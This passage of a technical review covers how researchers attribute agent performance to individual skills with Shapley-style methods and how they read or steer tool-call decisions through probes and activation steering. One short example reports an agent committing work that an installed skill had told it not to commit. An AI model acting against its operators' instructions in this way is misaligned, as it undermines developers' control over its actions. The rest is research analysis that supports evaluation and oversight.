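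The agents with learning methods could take up to 10 steps per task, while the plain agent could take up to 15. A simple program also removed duplicated text from the web pages the plain agent read. The plain agent had the highest average success rate with all three models tested and used the fewest tokens with two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.6-27B. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash, including versions of the plain agent without the text removal.

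| Agent | Maximum steps | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 41.4% | 73,000 |
| Plain | 15 | 45.4% | 83,000 |
| Plain, duplicate text removed | 15 | 44.8% | 74,000 |
| AWM | 10 | 39.3% | 99,000 |
| ASI | 10 | 41.0% | 107,000 |
| ReasoningBank | 10 | 39.3% | 83,000 |

Hajimiri and colleagues conclude that gains from these methods often disappear when the plain agent has a similar budget. With this model, the plain agent did at least as well overall with the same 10 steps, so AWM's results on the Reddit-like site are a better example. AWM solved 47.5% of the tasks there, while the plain agent solved 45.3% with 10 steps. With 15 steps and the duplicate text removed, the plain agent also solved 47.5%, and it used 72,000 tokens per task compared with AWM's 87,000.

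The budgets were only roughly equal because the researchers limited steps rather than tokens. The plain agent used fewer tokens than the other methods in most tasks and slightly more in a few. The learned material also varied in quality. On the shopping site, about half the times AWM extracted a workflow, it did so after a run that had actually failed, so a better check on what enters the library might change the result.

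The ordinary comparison is still useful alongside a budget-matched one. As Zhang points out, a developer deciding whether to install a library as it stands needs to know its total effect, including any benefit from the extra computation it uses. A developer with a fixed token budget needs to know what else the same tokens could achieve. For a library written in advance, this also depends on how often agents will use it. If *clean-dates* took 200,000 tokens to write and saves 5,000 tokens per file, the savings match the tokens spent writing it after 40 files. Hajimiri and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to methods that learn during use, where the agent spends tokens on learning again for every task.

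## Dividing a library's effect among skills and steps

A paired comparison can show that a library raises an agent's success rate, but a developer who wants to shorten the library also needs to know which skills produced the gain. The same question arises within a single skill, where a few steps may produce most of the gain. Leave-one-out, the obvious way to measure each skill's contribution, gives misleading results when skills overlap or depend on each other.

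### Why removing one skill at a time fails

Leave-one-out undervalues redundant skills, just as it undervalues repeated text. Suppose the wholesaler's developers correct *clean-dates* and then install *import-orders*, which converts dates equally well, so that either skill is enough to get the monthly totals right. Removing one skill has no effect while the other remains, so both score zero. A developer who trusted those scores would delete both and lose the whole benefit.

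If the agent instead succeeds only with both *clean-dates* and *monthly-summary*, each scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the real gain.

Skills often overlap. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the skills installed in 20,947 public code repositories and estimate that nearly one in four skills is installed alongside another that does the same job. Adding a similar skill cut use of the installed one by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill, but agents completed just as many tasks.

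Two such skills can still differ in ways that task completion doesn't reflect, so any division of credit depends on what the developers chose to measure. In one of Yan and colleagues' runs, a skill called *checkpoint* contained instructions to save a handoff note and not to commit any work. When a similar skill was also installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the similar skill instead and committed the work. The agent completed the task both times, so the two skills would look interchangeable if scored only on completion.

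Skills can also interfere with each other. *SkillFusion* (2026) reports that direct conflicts between skills lowered success on 164 programming tasks by 10.7 percentage points, redundant instructions by 6.5 and competing preferences by 4.7. All three together lowered it by 19.2 points, somewhat less than the 21.9-point sum of their separate effects.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a team's gain among its members. For a skill library, imagine adding the skills one at a time in every possible order, and noting how much the success rate changes when each one arrives. A skill's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders. For skill i in a library of n skills,

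φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other skills, |S| is the number of skills in the set, and v(S) is the success rate with only those skills. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the skills in S arrive before skill i.

With two skills, A and B, both fractions are ½:

φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

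If either skill is enough, this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. If the agent needs both, it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. B gets the same score in each case, so the two scores add up to the real gain of 1. The scores always add up to the real gain, because the changes from adding skills one at a time, in any order, sum to the difference between having the whole library and having none of it.

A developer can't tell from a score of ½ whether two skills are redundant or need each other. Deleting one leaves the library's effect unchanged in the first case and removes all of it in the second, so the developer still has to test the deletion.

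Calculating exact values for n skills means testing all 2ⁿ combinations. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which scores an agent's tools in this way, tests the agent with each tool removed in turn, then tests a random sample of the other combinations. With eight tools and a sampling rate of one half, it needs about 130 tests instead of 256. At the same rate, it would need more than 500,000 tests for 20 tools.

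### SKILLSV: the parts of a skill

*What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SKILLSV, which divides one skill's effect among its parts. A program cuts the skill into units. Each top-level list item, script and reference file is a unit. The name and description together form another unit, which always comes first.

Many combinations of units would make a broken skill. If an instruction calls for a missing script, the agent's failure shows only that the document no longer makes sense. SKILLSV therefore records which units depend on others: an instruction depends on the script it names, code on the definitions it uses, and table rows on their header. It adds each unit only after the units it depends on, and it keeps the units of a section together where it can.

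This restriction changes how credit is divided. Suppose *clean-dates* works only if it includes both the conversion script and the instruction to run it. The ordinary Shapley value gives each ½. SKILLSV's rules require the script to be added first. The script has no effect on its own, so it scores 0 and the instruction scores 1. A low score therefore doesn't justify deleting a unit that other units need.

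Deleting a unit also shortens the context, so Li and colleagues repeated the calculation on one benchmark, OfficeQA, replacing units with neutral placeholders of the same length. The score with placeholders measures what a unit's content contributes, and the difference between the two scores measures how much harm its length does. A unit with useful content whose length does a lot of harm is a candidate for shortening.

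To test the scores, the researchers planted units with known roles in artificial skills: a redundant pair, a pair that worked only together, a harmful unit and a useless one. SKILLSV recovered all the roles. Leave-one-out gave both redundant units a score of zero and counted the effect of the pair that worked only together twice. A language model asked to judge the units gave inconsistent answers. The researchers also found a redundant pair in a real spreadsheet skill, where removing either unit barely affected the score but removing both clearly lowered it.

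They then checked whether the unit scores add up to the measured gain from the skill's content. The agent ran on GPT-5.5, and the figures are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Units | Measured gain | Sum of SKILLSV scores | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 16 | 15.0 | 14.6 | −12.5 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 25 | 19.8 | 18.8 | 87.5 |
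| SpreadsheetBench | 49 | 50.0 | 47.9 | −50.0 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 48 | 5.0 | 5.2 | −50.0 |

The SKILLSV sums are close to the measured gains, but they would be close even if the wrong units had received the credit. Every order starts with the skill's name and description alone and ends with the complete skill, so its changes add up to the difference between the two, however that difference is divided among the units. SKILLSV used 12 orders with eight tasks each, and its four sums correspond to net gains of 14, 18, 46 and 5 successes in 96 attempts. Their closeness to the measured gains therefore shows that those attempts were representative of the larger set of tasks.

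The comparison with leave-one-out also looks unequal. All four leave-one-out sums are multiples of 12.5 points, or one task in eight, which suggests that the researchers tested each removal on only eight tasks. Errors of that size add up quickly over 49 units.

Pruning is a better test, because it uses new tasks. Li and colleagues removed units one by one, starting with the lowest-scoring, and measured success as the skill shrank. Across the four benchmarks, the area under the curve was 0.026 larger with SKILLSV's ranking than with leave-one-out's, 0.049 larger than with the model judge's and 0.082 larger than with random removal. None of the 95% intervals for these differences included zero. When a model used the scores to edit the skills, it cut them to 69% of their length and success fell by 1.3 points, on average. Li and colleagues call this compression lossless, which is too strong.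 On LiveMath, the edited skill kept 96% of its length and scored 4.8 points lower, with an interval from 14.5 points lower to 4.8 higher.

The paper also reports that a few units hold most of the value. On ALFWorld, the top 10% of units account for all of it. This may be partly because SKILLSV stops early to save runs. In each ordering of the units, it stops adding them once the partial skill matches the full skill's score on the eight tasks, and gives the remaining units a zero for that ordering. The ALFWorld agent succeeded on 90% of tasks without any of the skill's content and 95% with all of it, so SKILLSV probably stopped after a unit or two in many orderings.

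### SkillShapley: exact values for short skills

In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided three short skills from SkillsBench into steps by hand. For each skill, they tested every combination of steps on three instances of the task, instead of sampling combinations.

| Skill | Steps | Combinations | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a factory schedule | 9 | 512 | 1,536 |
| Filling in a Word offer letter | 10 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
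| Turning a dialogue script into a graph | 11 | 2,048 | 6,144 |

One of the valuable steps, worth 0.116, was a block of code in the scheduling skill for trying the usual machine first and looking for another only if the delay passed a threshold. A sentence in the offer-letter skill about why Word behaves in a certain way scored −0.019. The researchers conclude that the best steps connect a condition to an action, while background facts rarely change what the agent does next.

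Even exact values can reflect chance, because they are exact only for the results the researchers got. In the worst case, where every combination of the ten offer-letter steps has a 50% chance of success on each instance, the standard error of a step's value would be about 0.06, which is three times the size of the −0.019.

In the removal tests, success fell faster when the researchers removed the steps with the highest Shapley values first than when they ordered the steps by leave-one-out, by each step's score on its own, or at random. But this test favours the Shapley value, because the success rate after each removal was an average over all the combinations without the removed steps, and the Shapley values came from similar averages of the same results. Leave-one-out uses only the results for the full skill and the versions with one step missing. SKILLSV's pruning test is more convincing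 because it measured success on tasks that were not used for scoring.

Longer skills need sampling, and Liu and colleagues propose a method called BAES. It uses the fact that a step's Shapley value can also be written as

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ μᵢₖ,

where μᵢₖ is the average change from adding step i to a combination of k other steps, and k runs from 0 to n − 1. BAES estimates these averages as follows:

1. Test the empty skill, the full skill, each step alone, and the full skill with each step missing.
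2. Add combinations that differ by one step from many of those already tested, since every such pair provides a comparison.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on the averages with few comparisons or widely varying ones.

In a pilot with ten steps, 99 combinations chosen in this way gave 206 comparisons, while the same number of combinations built by adding steps in random orders gave 115 distinct comparisons. The budget was at most 3n² combinations, or 243, 300 and 363 for the three skills. At small budgets, BAES had a lower average error than four other sampling methods. Its estimates are biased because it samples the most variable comparisons more heavily, and the researchers recommend it for ranking steps rather than for exact figures.

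BAES's error could be measured only on skills short enough for an exact calculation, so its accuracy on longer skills is unknown. A skill with 50 steps would have a budget of 7,500 combinations, or 22,500 runs if each combination is run on three instances.

### ASSAY: hiding skills task by task

*Not All Skills Help* describes ASSAY, which scores whole skills in a library using far fewer runs, though the scores are much noisier. In each of 12 trials, a program includes each skill with a probability of 40%, and the agent attempts the same 15 development tasks. A skill's score on a task is the agent's success rate in trials with the skill minus its success rate in trials without it. Every run provides evidence about every skill, so 180 runs are enough for a library of any size.

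For the two pairs of spreadsheet skills, this procedure would on average give these scores:

| Method | Either skill is enough | The agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Random masking at 40% | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

When either skill is enough, a skill matters only if the other is hidden, which happens 60% of the time. When the agent needs both, each skill matters only if the other is visible. The masking scores therefore don't add up to the gain. If the program included each skill half the time, the scores would estimate the Banzhaf value, which gives every combination equal weight. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which scored training data rather than skills, found that the Banzhaf value's rankings withstand noise best among a family of rules that includes the Shapley value.

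ASSAY uses the scores to rewrite, remove and merge skills. Then, for each new task, it finds the eight most similar development tasks, averages each skill's scores on them, and hides any skill with a predicted effect below −0.10. If too few skills would remain, it shows the whole library.

In one example, the agent had to buy a coffee grinder that fit a 6.3-by-6.3-inch space, from a seller rated at least 4.5. Without skills, it failed to enforce the size limit. It also failed with the full library, which the paper attributes to two irrelevant skills, one for verifying Spotify playback and one for checking the side effects of actions. When ASSAY hid those two skills, the agent succeeded. The Spotify skill had an average score of −0.067 on the development tasks. A single success could also be due to chance, so the overall results are better evidence.

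The main test used AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated consumer apps, with 168 normal and 417 harder tasks:

| Model | Normal tasks, no skills | Normal tasks, ASSAY | Harder tasks, no skills | Harder tasks, ASSAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 71.4% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 75.6% | 50.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 77.4% | 52.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 88.7% | 81.1% | 85.4% |
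| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.1% | 83.3% | 47.0% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 89.3% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 81.0% | 49.4% | 54.9% |

With its original library and no ASSAY, GPT-5.1 solved 49.9% of the harder tasks, fewer than it solved without skills. ASSAY hid an average of 5.5 skills on 329 of those 417 tasks and used the full library on the other 88. GPT-5.1's reported overall success rate of 66.4% is doubtful, because its reported rates on the three difficulty levels (88.9%, 68.7% and 71.3%) are all higher.

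Hiding skills accounts for about half of GPT-5.1's gain on the normal tasks. Five handwritten templates added 6.0 points, rewriting the library added 2.0, and hiding skills added 7.5. Hiding the skills with the best scores instead lowered performance by 4.7 points, so the scores are informative. On a second benchmark, of customer-service tasks, five of the seven models improved by about 2 to 9 points and two did not change.

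The scores of individual skills are much less reliable. A typical skill appeared in about five of the 12 trials, so its score on one task has a standard deviation of up to 0.29. By the paper's calculation, a test would detect a true effect of 0.30 only 38.5% of the time. The scores of more than 90% of GPT-5.1's skills vary by at least 0.40 between tasks, which the paper interprets as evidence that these skills help on some tasks and hurt on others. But it also calculates that nearly every skill with no effect would vary that much. The contact-checking skill's scores of +0.50 and −0.67 could therefore be largely due to chance.

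### What each method explains, and at what cost

| | SKILLSV | SkillShapley | ASSAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Parts of one skill, averaged over many tasks | Steps of one skill, averaged over three task instances | Whole skills, separately for each development task |
| Runs needed | About 1,860 for 50 units | 1,536 to 6,144 for exact values, or at most 729 to 1,089 with BAES | 180 per model |
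| Evidence behind a score | Up to 96 paired attempts per unit | Three attempts per combination | About five attempts with the skill and seven without it |

The figure for SKILLSV comes from Li and colleagues' formula for the number of runs, assuming ten orders and both kinds of removal. Testing every step of those orders on 40 tasks would take 40,800 runs. With its shortcut, SKILLSV can pick out a few important units, but it cannot reliably rank the rest, because the average unit of the spreadsheet skill was worth only about one percentage point, or one success in 96 attempts.

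ASSAY's small number of runs has a similar drawback. With only 12 trials, some skills appear in nearly the same trials, so a harmful skill can lower the score of a harmless one. With 50 trials, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 would rise to 98%, but this would require 750 runs.

A developer who wants to shorten a long skill would do best with SKILLSV, or with exact values if the skill has about ten steps. ASSAY is more useful for deciding which skills to show for a given kind of task. The scores are specific to the model and harness used to compute them. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) found that the same skills helped under some combinations of model and harness and hurt under others on 36.78% of tasks.

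### From an average to a single run

Like a success rate, a skill's average score cannot show whether the skill helped or harmed in one disputed run. Calculating a Shapley value for the London sheet alone would not fully solve this, because half of the weight would go to comparisons without *monthly-summary*, although the agent had both skills in the disputed run. With *clean-dates* and *import-orders*, each skill would score ½ even if the log showed that the agent had opened only one of them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects more broadly that the mathematical properties of these values do not match what people expect from an explanation. For a single run, it is more relevant to replay the decision with and without the twenty-row rule.

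*MASkills* (2026) describes a method for teams of agents that needs no reruns. A language model reads one run and judges how each skill call affected the result, compared with what would have happened without it. It also gives the agent separate feedback on anything that no single skill explains. However, the model judges the comparison without testing it, and the model judge in Li and colleagues' experiments did poorly even when the right answers were known.

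### When the library changes

A skill's score can change when other skills are added or deleted. If *clean-dates* and *import-orders* are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of ½. Installing a third equivalent skill makes each value ⅓, while deleting *import-orders* from the original pair raises the value of *clean-dates* to 1. A developer should therefore recalculate the scores after each deletion.

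Random masking makes large groups of duplicates look even less valuable. If any one of six identical skills is enough for success, each matters only when the other five are hidden. This happens with probability 0.6⁵, so each skill scores about 0.08. Before merging duplicates, ASSAY removes skills that score within 0.10 of zero, so its rule would select all six for removal. Testing the smaller library on the development tasks should reveal the mistake.

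The number of skills shown to the agent also matters. In *EconSkills* (2026), a web agent solved 28.1% of 360 tasks without skills, 11.4% when it saw all 50 skills, and 28.3% when it saw five that a search had picked for the task. A skill that helps in a group of five could therefore appear useless when the agent sees all 50. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports gains of 18 to 19 points on tasks with up to three skills and 10 points on tasks with four or more, although the tasks also differed.

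All three scoring methods assume that the skill or library stays fixed while they measure it. *Not All Skills Help* leaves updating scores for a growing library to future work. Zhang suggests that developers whose library keeps changing should evaluate the rule for admitting skills. Nobody has yet found a way to do that without repeating the library's whole history under each rule.

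## Reading tool decisions inside the model

Running a task with and without a skill can show that the skill changed the result, but not what happened inside the model between reading the skill and writing the next tool call. If the model's files can be downloaded, researchers can record and alter its internal activity between those two steps.

### Activations and how researchers study them

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. These numbers are the model's activations. The list for the last token of the prompt matters most here, because the model calculates the first token of its reply from it. Researchers use four main techniques:

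- A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations and predicts something, such as whether the task requires a tool. If it works on new examples, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. This can suggest what a signal consists of, although the labels are informed guesses.
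- Activation patching copies activations from one run into another at a chosen layer and token, then lets the model continue. If the action changes to match the run they came from, the copied activations were enough to determine it.
- Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations. If the action changes, that direction can control it, though a strong push may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use.

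Most of the studies below measure prediction by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect.

### Whether to call a tool

Agents often call tools they don't need. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, such as naming the capital of France. They had six models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, answer without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed. They then trained a linear probe on 900 tasks to predict necessity from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

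Sun and colleagues compare the probe mainly with what the models write about their need for tools. When two Llama models had to reason about this need before acting, they wrote that they would call a tool but failed to produce a valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for one model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the other. A simpler comparison would be a classifier that uses only the words of the task. The hard tasks include trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented events, so their wording reveals a lot about whether a tool is needed. The probe's AUROC was still at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, so the probe did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones, but it may have been recognising types of task.

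The researchers then used the probe to choose whether the model's reply opened with a sentence saying it would answer directly or one saying it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models that tools were expensive cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The probe's signal is therefore useful, but the intervention changed the text of the reply rather than the activations, so it can't show that the model itself relies on that signal.

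In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), who work at the bank Barclays, studied steps from longer runs, using GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. About half the steps required a tool, so always giving the same answer would be right about 51% of the time. Probes on the raw activations were right 82% of the time for GPT-OSS and 81% for Gemma. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features were right 75% and 71% of the time, but Tatsat and Shater prefer them because an auditor can inspect the features. The labels of the most predictive features include "numerical values, sequences" and "legal and formal language", which suggests that the probes partly recognise subjects that tend to require tools.

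Another probe predicted whether the next tool call was low, medium or high risk. Using sparse-autoencoder features, it was right 90% of the time for GPT-OSS and 89% for Gemma, but always answering "low" would have scored 89% and 87%. It still identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma.

To test the features, Tatsat and Shater set ten of them to zero and reran the GPT-OSS tool-need probe. The probe's prediction reversed on four of ten steps. This shows what the probe depends on, but not whether the model would have acted differently, because they did not change the model's own activations.

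### Steering models away from unnecessary calls

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed models' activations. In one example, a user asks an agent to play music on Spotify without naming the song or the device. The agent should ask for the missing details, but it calls the tool. Six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters acted correctly on 92% to 99% of requests that required a tool call, but on only 2% to 42% of those that did not.

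Using sparse autoencoders, Shi and colleagues found one group of features that was more active before calls and another that was more active before requests for information. They subtracted the average activity of the second group from that of the first to get a margin, m, and fitted

Pr(call) = σ(βm + β₀),

where σ converts any number into a probability and σ(0) is 50%. If only the difference in activity mattered, β₀ would be zero and equal activity would give an even chance of a call. For Qwen3.5-4B, the estimated chance at equal activity was 89%, and β₀ was positive for all six models. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models have a built-in bias towards calling. The pattern held in 34 of 36 combinations of model and autoencoder settings. But equal average activity in two selected groups of features need not mean equal evidence for and against a call, so β₀ may partly reflect which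 features the researchers selected.

They then steered the models away from calling tools by the amount that should cancel β₀. For comparison, they left the activations alone and added an instruction to ask before acting if details were missing. The table shows the share of all requests that each model handled correctly.

| Model | Unchanged | Added instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
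| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.9% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 55.2% | 59.2% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.1% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 66.0% | 66.1% | 68.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.3% | 59.0% | 70.1% |

Steering helped four models, mostly by a few points, and the instruction worked better on both Gemma models. The instruction also made models call tools far too rarely. Qwen3.5-9B made only 68% of the necessary calls with the instruction, compared with 92% under steering.

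### One direction that starts and stops calls

The clearest evidence that an internal state controls tool calls comes from Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, a study from October 2026. Its main model, Qwen3-8B, starts every tool call with a special token, so the decision is visible in the first token of the reply. The procedure was:

1. Write pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and keep the pairs in which the model calls a tool for the first verb and replies in text for the second.
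2. Copy the activations at the last token of the "write" prompt into the "discuss" run, one layer at a time. At layer 24, this produced a call in all 200 test pairs.
3. Average the difference between the two prompts' activations at that point over 300 other pairs. The result is the tool-call vector.
4. Add the vector when the model would reply in text, and subtract it when the model would call a tool.

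The vector also worked outside the coding requests that produced it:

| Decisions tested | Calls stopped by subtracting | Calls started by adding |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Steps in long customer-service runs | 37% | 70% |
| Requests that imply a task without naming an action | 93% | – |

For web search, databases and email, the researchers adjusted the vector's length to suit each task. In the customer-service runs, a random vector of the same length stopped 1.5% of calls and started none, so the effect there is real, but the model still made most of its calls after the vector was subtracted. Six other models gave broadly similar results, though transfer to new kinds of task was weakest in Granite-3.3-8B.

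Gong and colleagues argue that the vector mainly reflects suppression. With neutral requests, the average probability of a call was 85%, and verbs such as "discuss" lowered it to 0.4%. The tendency to call came largely from the part of the prompt that shows the model how to format a tool call, and calls almost disappeared when the researchers removed it. In the layers where the vector forms, they also broke the activity down into features. Features more active for "discuss" contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active for "write". Switching off five of the suppressing features made the model call a tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts.

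Verbs that ask for action probably contribute too. When the prompt contained the task but no request, the model called a tool 32% of the time, and adding a verb such as "write" raised this to 100%. How much of the difference counts as suppression depends on which prompt is treated as neutral.

This may explain why the agent in the spreadsheet run ran Python code when a formula would have worked. The formatting instructions may have made some tool call likely before the agent considered the task. A developer with an open model could test this by removing the instructions. The study doesn't assess whether a call was useful or whether the tool was the right one.

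### Which tool to call

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how models choose between tools. For each tool, they recorded the model's activations at the end of two or three example requests and averaged them into a vector. To predict which tool a new request needed, they found the vector closest to its activations. To steer the model from one tool to another, they added a multiple of the difference between the two tools' vectors to the model's activations.

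In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering at the last layer switched the call to the chosen tool for 56% to 78% of 210 tool pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of cases, and random vectors switched the call for at most three of the 210 pairs. On steps from stored customer-service conversations, steering succeeded 31% to 43% of the time.

Reading the tool choice from the model's activations proved harder than steering it. A sentence encoder, which represents the meaning of the request without using the agent's model, identified the right tool about as well as the activations did. On a benchmark with ten similar tools, the encoder was right 75% of the time, compared with 43% to 77% for the activations of three models. The activations might therefore reveal only what the user asked for.

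To separate the model's choice from the request, Wu and colleagues shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the choice for the same request. In those cases, only the activations of Gemma 3 4B clearly showed the model's own choice. They pointed to the tool it had chosen in 172 cases and to the tool it chose under the other order in 75. The corresponding counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose result did not pass the test the researchers had set in advance.

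Steering at the last layer can also be explained by the vector simply raising the score of the target tool's name. Forcing the first token of that name worked better than steering. Steering also failed to turn a call to *get_weather* into a call to *get_news*, because both names start with the same token. In the middle layers, however, the vector switched more calls than a vector built only to raise the name's score. Removing the part of the vector that raises the scores of tool names left at least 92% of its switches intact. Part of the choice therefore forms before the model selects a name.

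### How one call depends on another

The studies so far look at one decision at a time. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) tested whether activations also show which calls rely on earlier results. If an agent looks up a customer and then uses the customer's number to find an order, the second call depends on the first. They marked a dependency whenever at least four consecutive characters of one call's result reappeared in a later call's arguments.

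They collected 105 customer-service runs by Qwen3-32B, with 1,129 pairs of calls and 286 dependencies, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of both calls. Because later calls often depend on the ones just before them, they also trained classifiers on simpler information:

| Information available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Positions of the two calls in the run | 0.79 |
| Positions and tool names | 0.82 |
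| Positions, tool names and overlapping text | 0.83 |
| Activations | 0.87 |

The activations help somewhat, but most of the accuracy is available without them. The probe did better on indirect dependencies, which pass through another call, with an AUROC of 0.99 compared with 0.82 for positions alone. Sun and Kazakov caution that the comparison cases for indirect dependencies were easier to rule out. On a benchmark where the model plans all its calls at once, the activations added no information beyond position.

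The researchers then copied activations from runs with a different dependency. This slightly shifted the probe's reading at a later point, so the information had spread through the model. But the agent's next call never changed, and neither did Llama-3.3-70B's.

This definition of dependency would miss the most important link in the spreadsheet run. The totals depend on the conversion script because it changed the sheet, but the script returns only a count of converted cells, which doesn't have to appear in any later call.

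### Why a model may not use what a probe can find

A probe can find information in activations that has no effect on the agent's action. In the London sheet, the first numbers in the dates increase, which is a clue that the day comes first. Suppose a developer trains a probe on thousands of date columns, and it correctly predicts "day-first" from the activations just before the agent chooses month-first. The model has processed the clue, but something else determined the setting. Training a probe rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not the model's later layers use it.

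To test whether a model uses information found in its activations, researchers have to change those activations and see whether the agent acts differently. They also have to make a random change of the same size as a control. Gong and colleagues found a state and have strong evidence, by this standard, that models use it. Wu and colleagues show that part of the choice between tools depends on the vectors they studied. Sun and Kazakov ran this kind of test for dependencies and found no effect on behaviour.

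A test that shows no effect can also be misleading, because the model may hold the same information at many tokens. Changing it at one token leaves the other copies in place, much as removing one of two redundant skills leaves the result unchanged.

### Belief and action in a grid world

A different approach asks whether an agent acts sensibly given what its activations contain. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, published in October 2026, used a small maze in which GPT-OSS 20B had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent saw the whole maze at every step, and the researchers knew the best moves. They separated three things over 3,194 decisions:

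- For beliefs, probes on the activations estimated the probability of each possible state: where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open.
- For preferences, a separate model assigned a value to each state so as to predict the moves the agent made. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.
- For choices, they recorded the move itself.

The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best move under the estimated beliefs minus the expected value of the move the agent made. For an invented example, suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 20% chance that it is in cell B:

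| Move | Value if in A | Value if in B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Right | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

If the agent moves right, the gap is 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44. An agent that knew its cell could always get 1.0, so the remaining uncertainty lowers the result by 0.20 even if the agent makes the best move.

Okcu and colleagues found that the average gap fell from 0.47 for moves they forced before the agent had reasoned to 0.27 for its final moves afterwards. The probes also became less accurate. On states absent from their training data, they identified the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with the agent's beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

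That conclusion depends heavily on the estimated preferences. With four possible moves, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the preference model correctly predicted new moves only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate preferences for before and after reasoning, so part of the fall in the gap could come from a change in the estimates rather than in the agent.

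Other results don't depend on the preference model. In three cases, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The researchers also interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with a change in whether the agent's reports about the maze were correct.

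The researchers then tried to change the agent's move. Adding a sentence that recommended the agent's second choice switched its preference every time when the eventual move had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. Steering the activations at the end of the reasoning produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random vector. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens produced it in 21%.

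Okcu and colleagues chose that point because a probe could measure there how firmly the agent had decided, which is different from which move it preferred. The earlier reasoning also stayed in the context when they edited the activations, so the model could still draw on it. The experiment shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee control over the agent, but a different edit might have worked.

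### What a developer gains

A probe can give a warning before a call happens, and it doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its behaviour, which is often incomplete. When Tatsat and Shater replayed 760 runs, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 343 (34%) of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about 258 of these omissions. The probe also raises false alarms. In the main test, it predicted a call at 225 of the 966 steps that did not need one.

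A probe may have to be retrained or adjusted for each new set of tasks. On a benchmark the probes had not been trained for, GPT-OSS's probe matched the correct decision 88% of the time, compared with 84% for the agent itself. Gemma's probe matched it 78% of the time, compared with 88% for the agent, so following the probe instead of the agent would have led to more wrong decisions.

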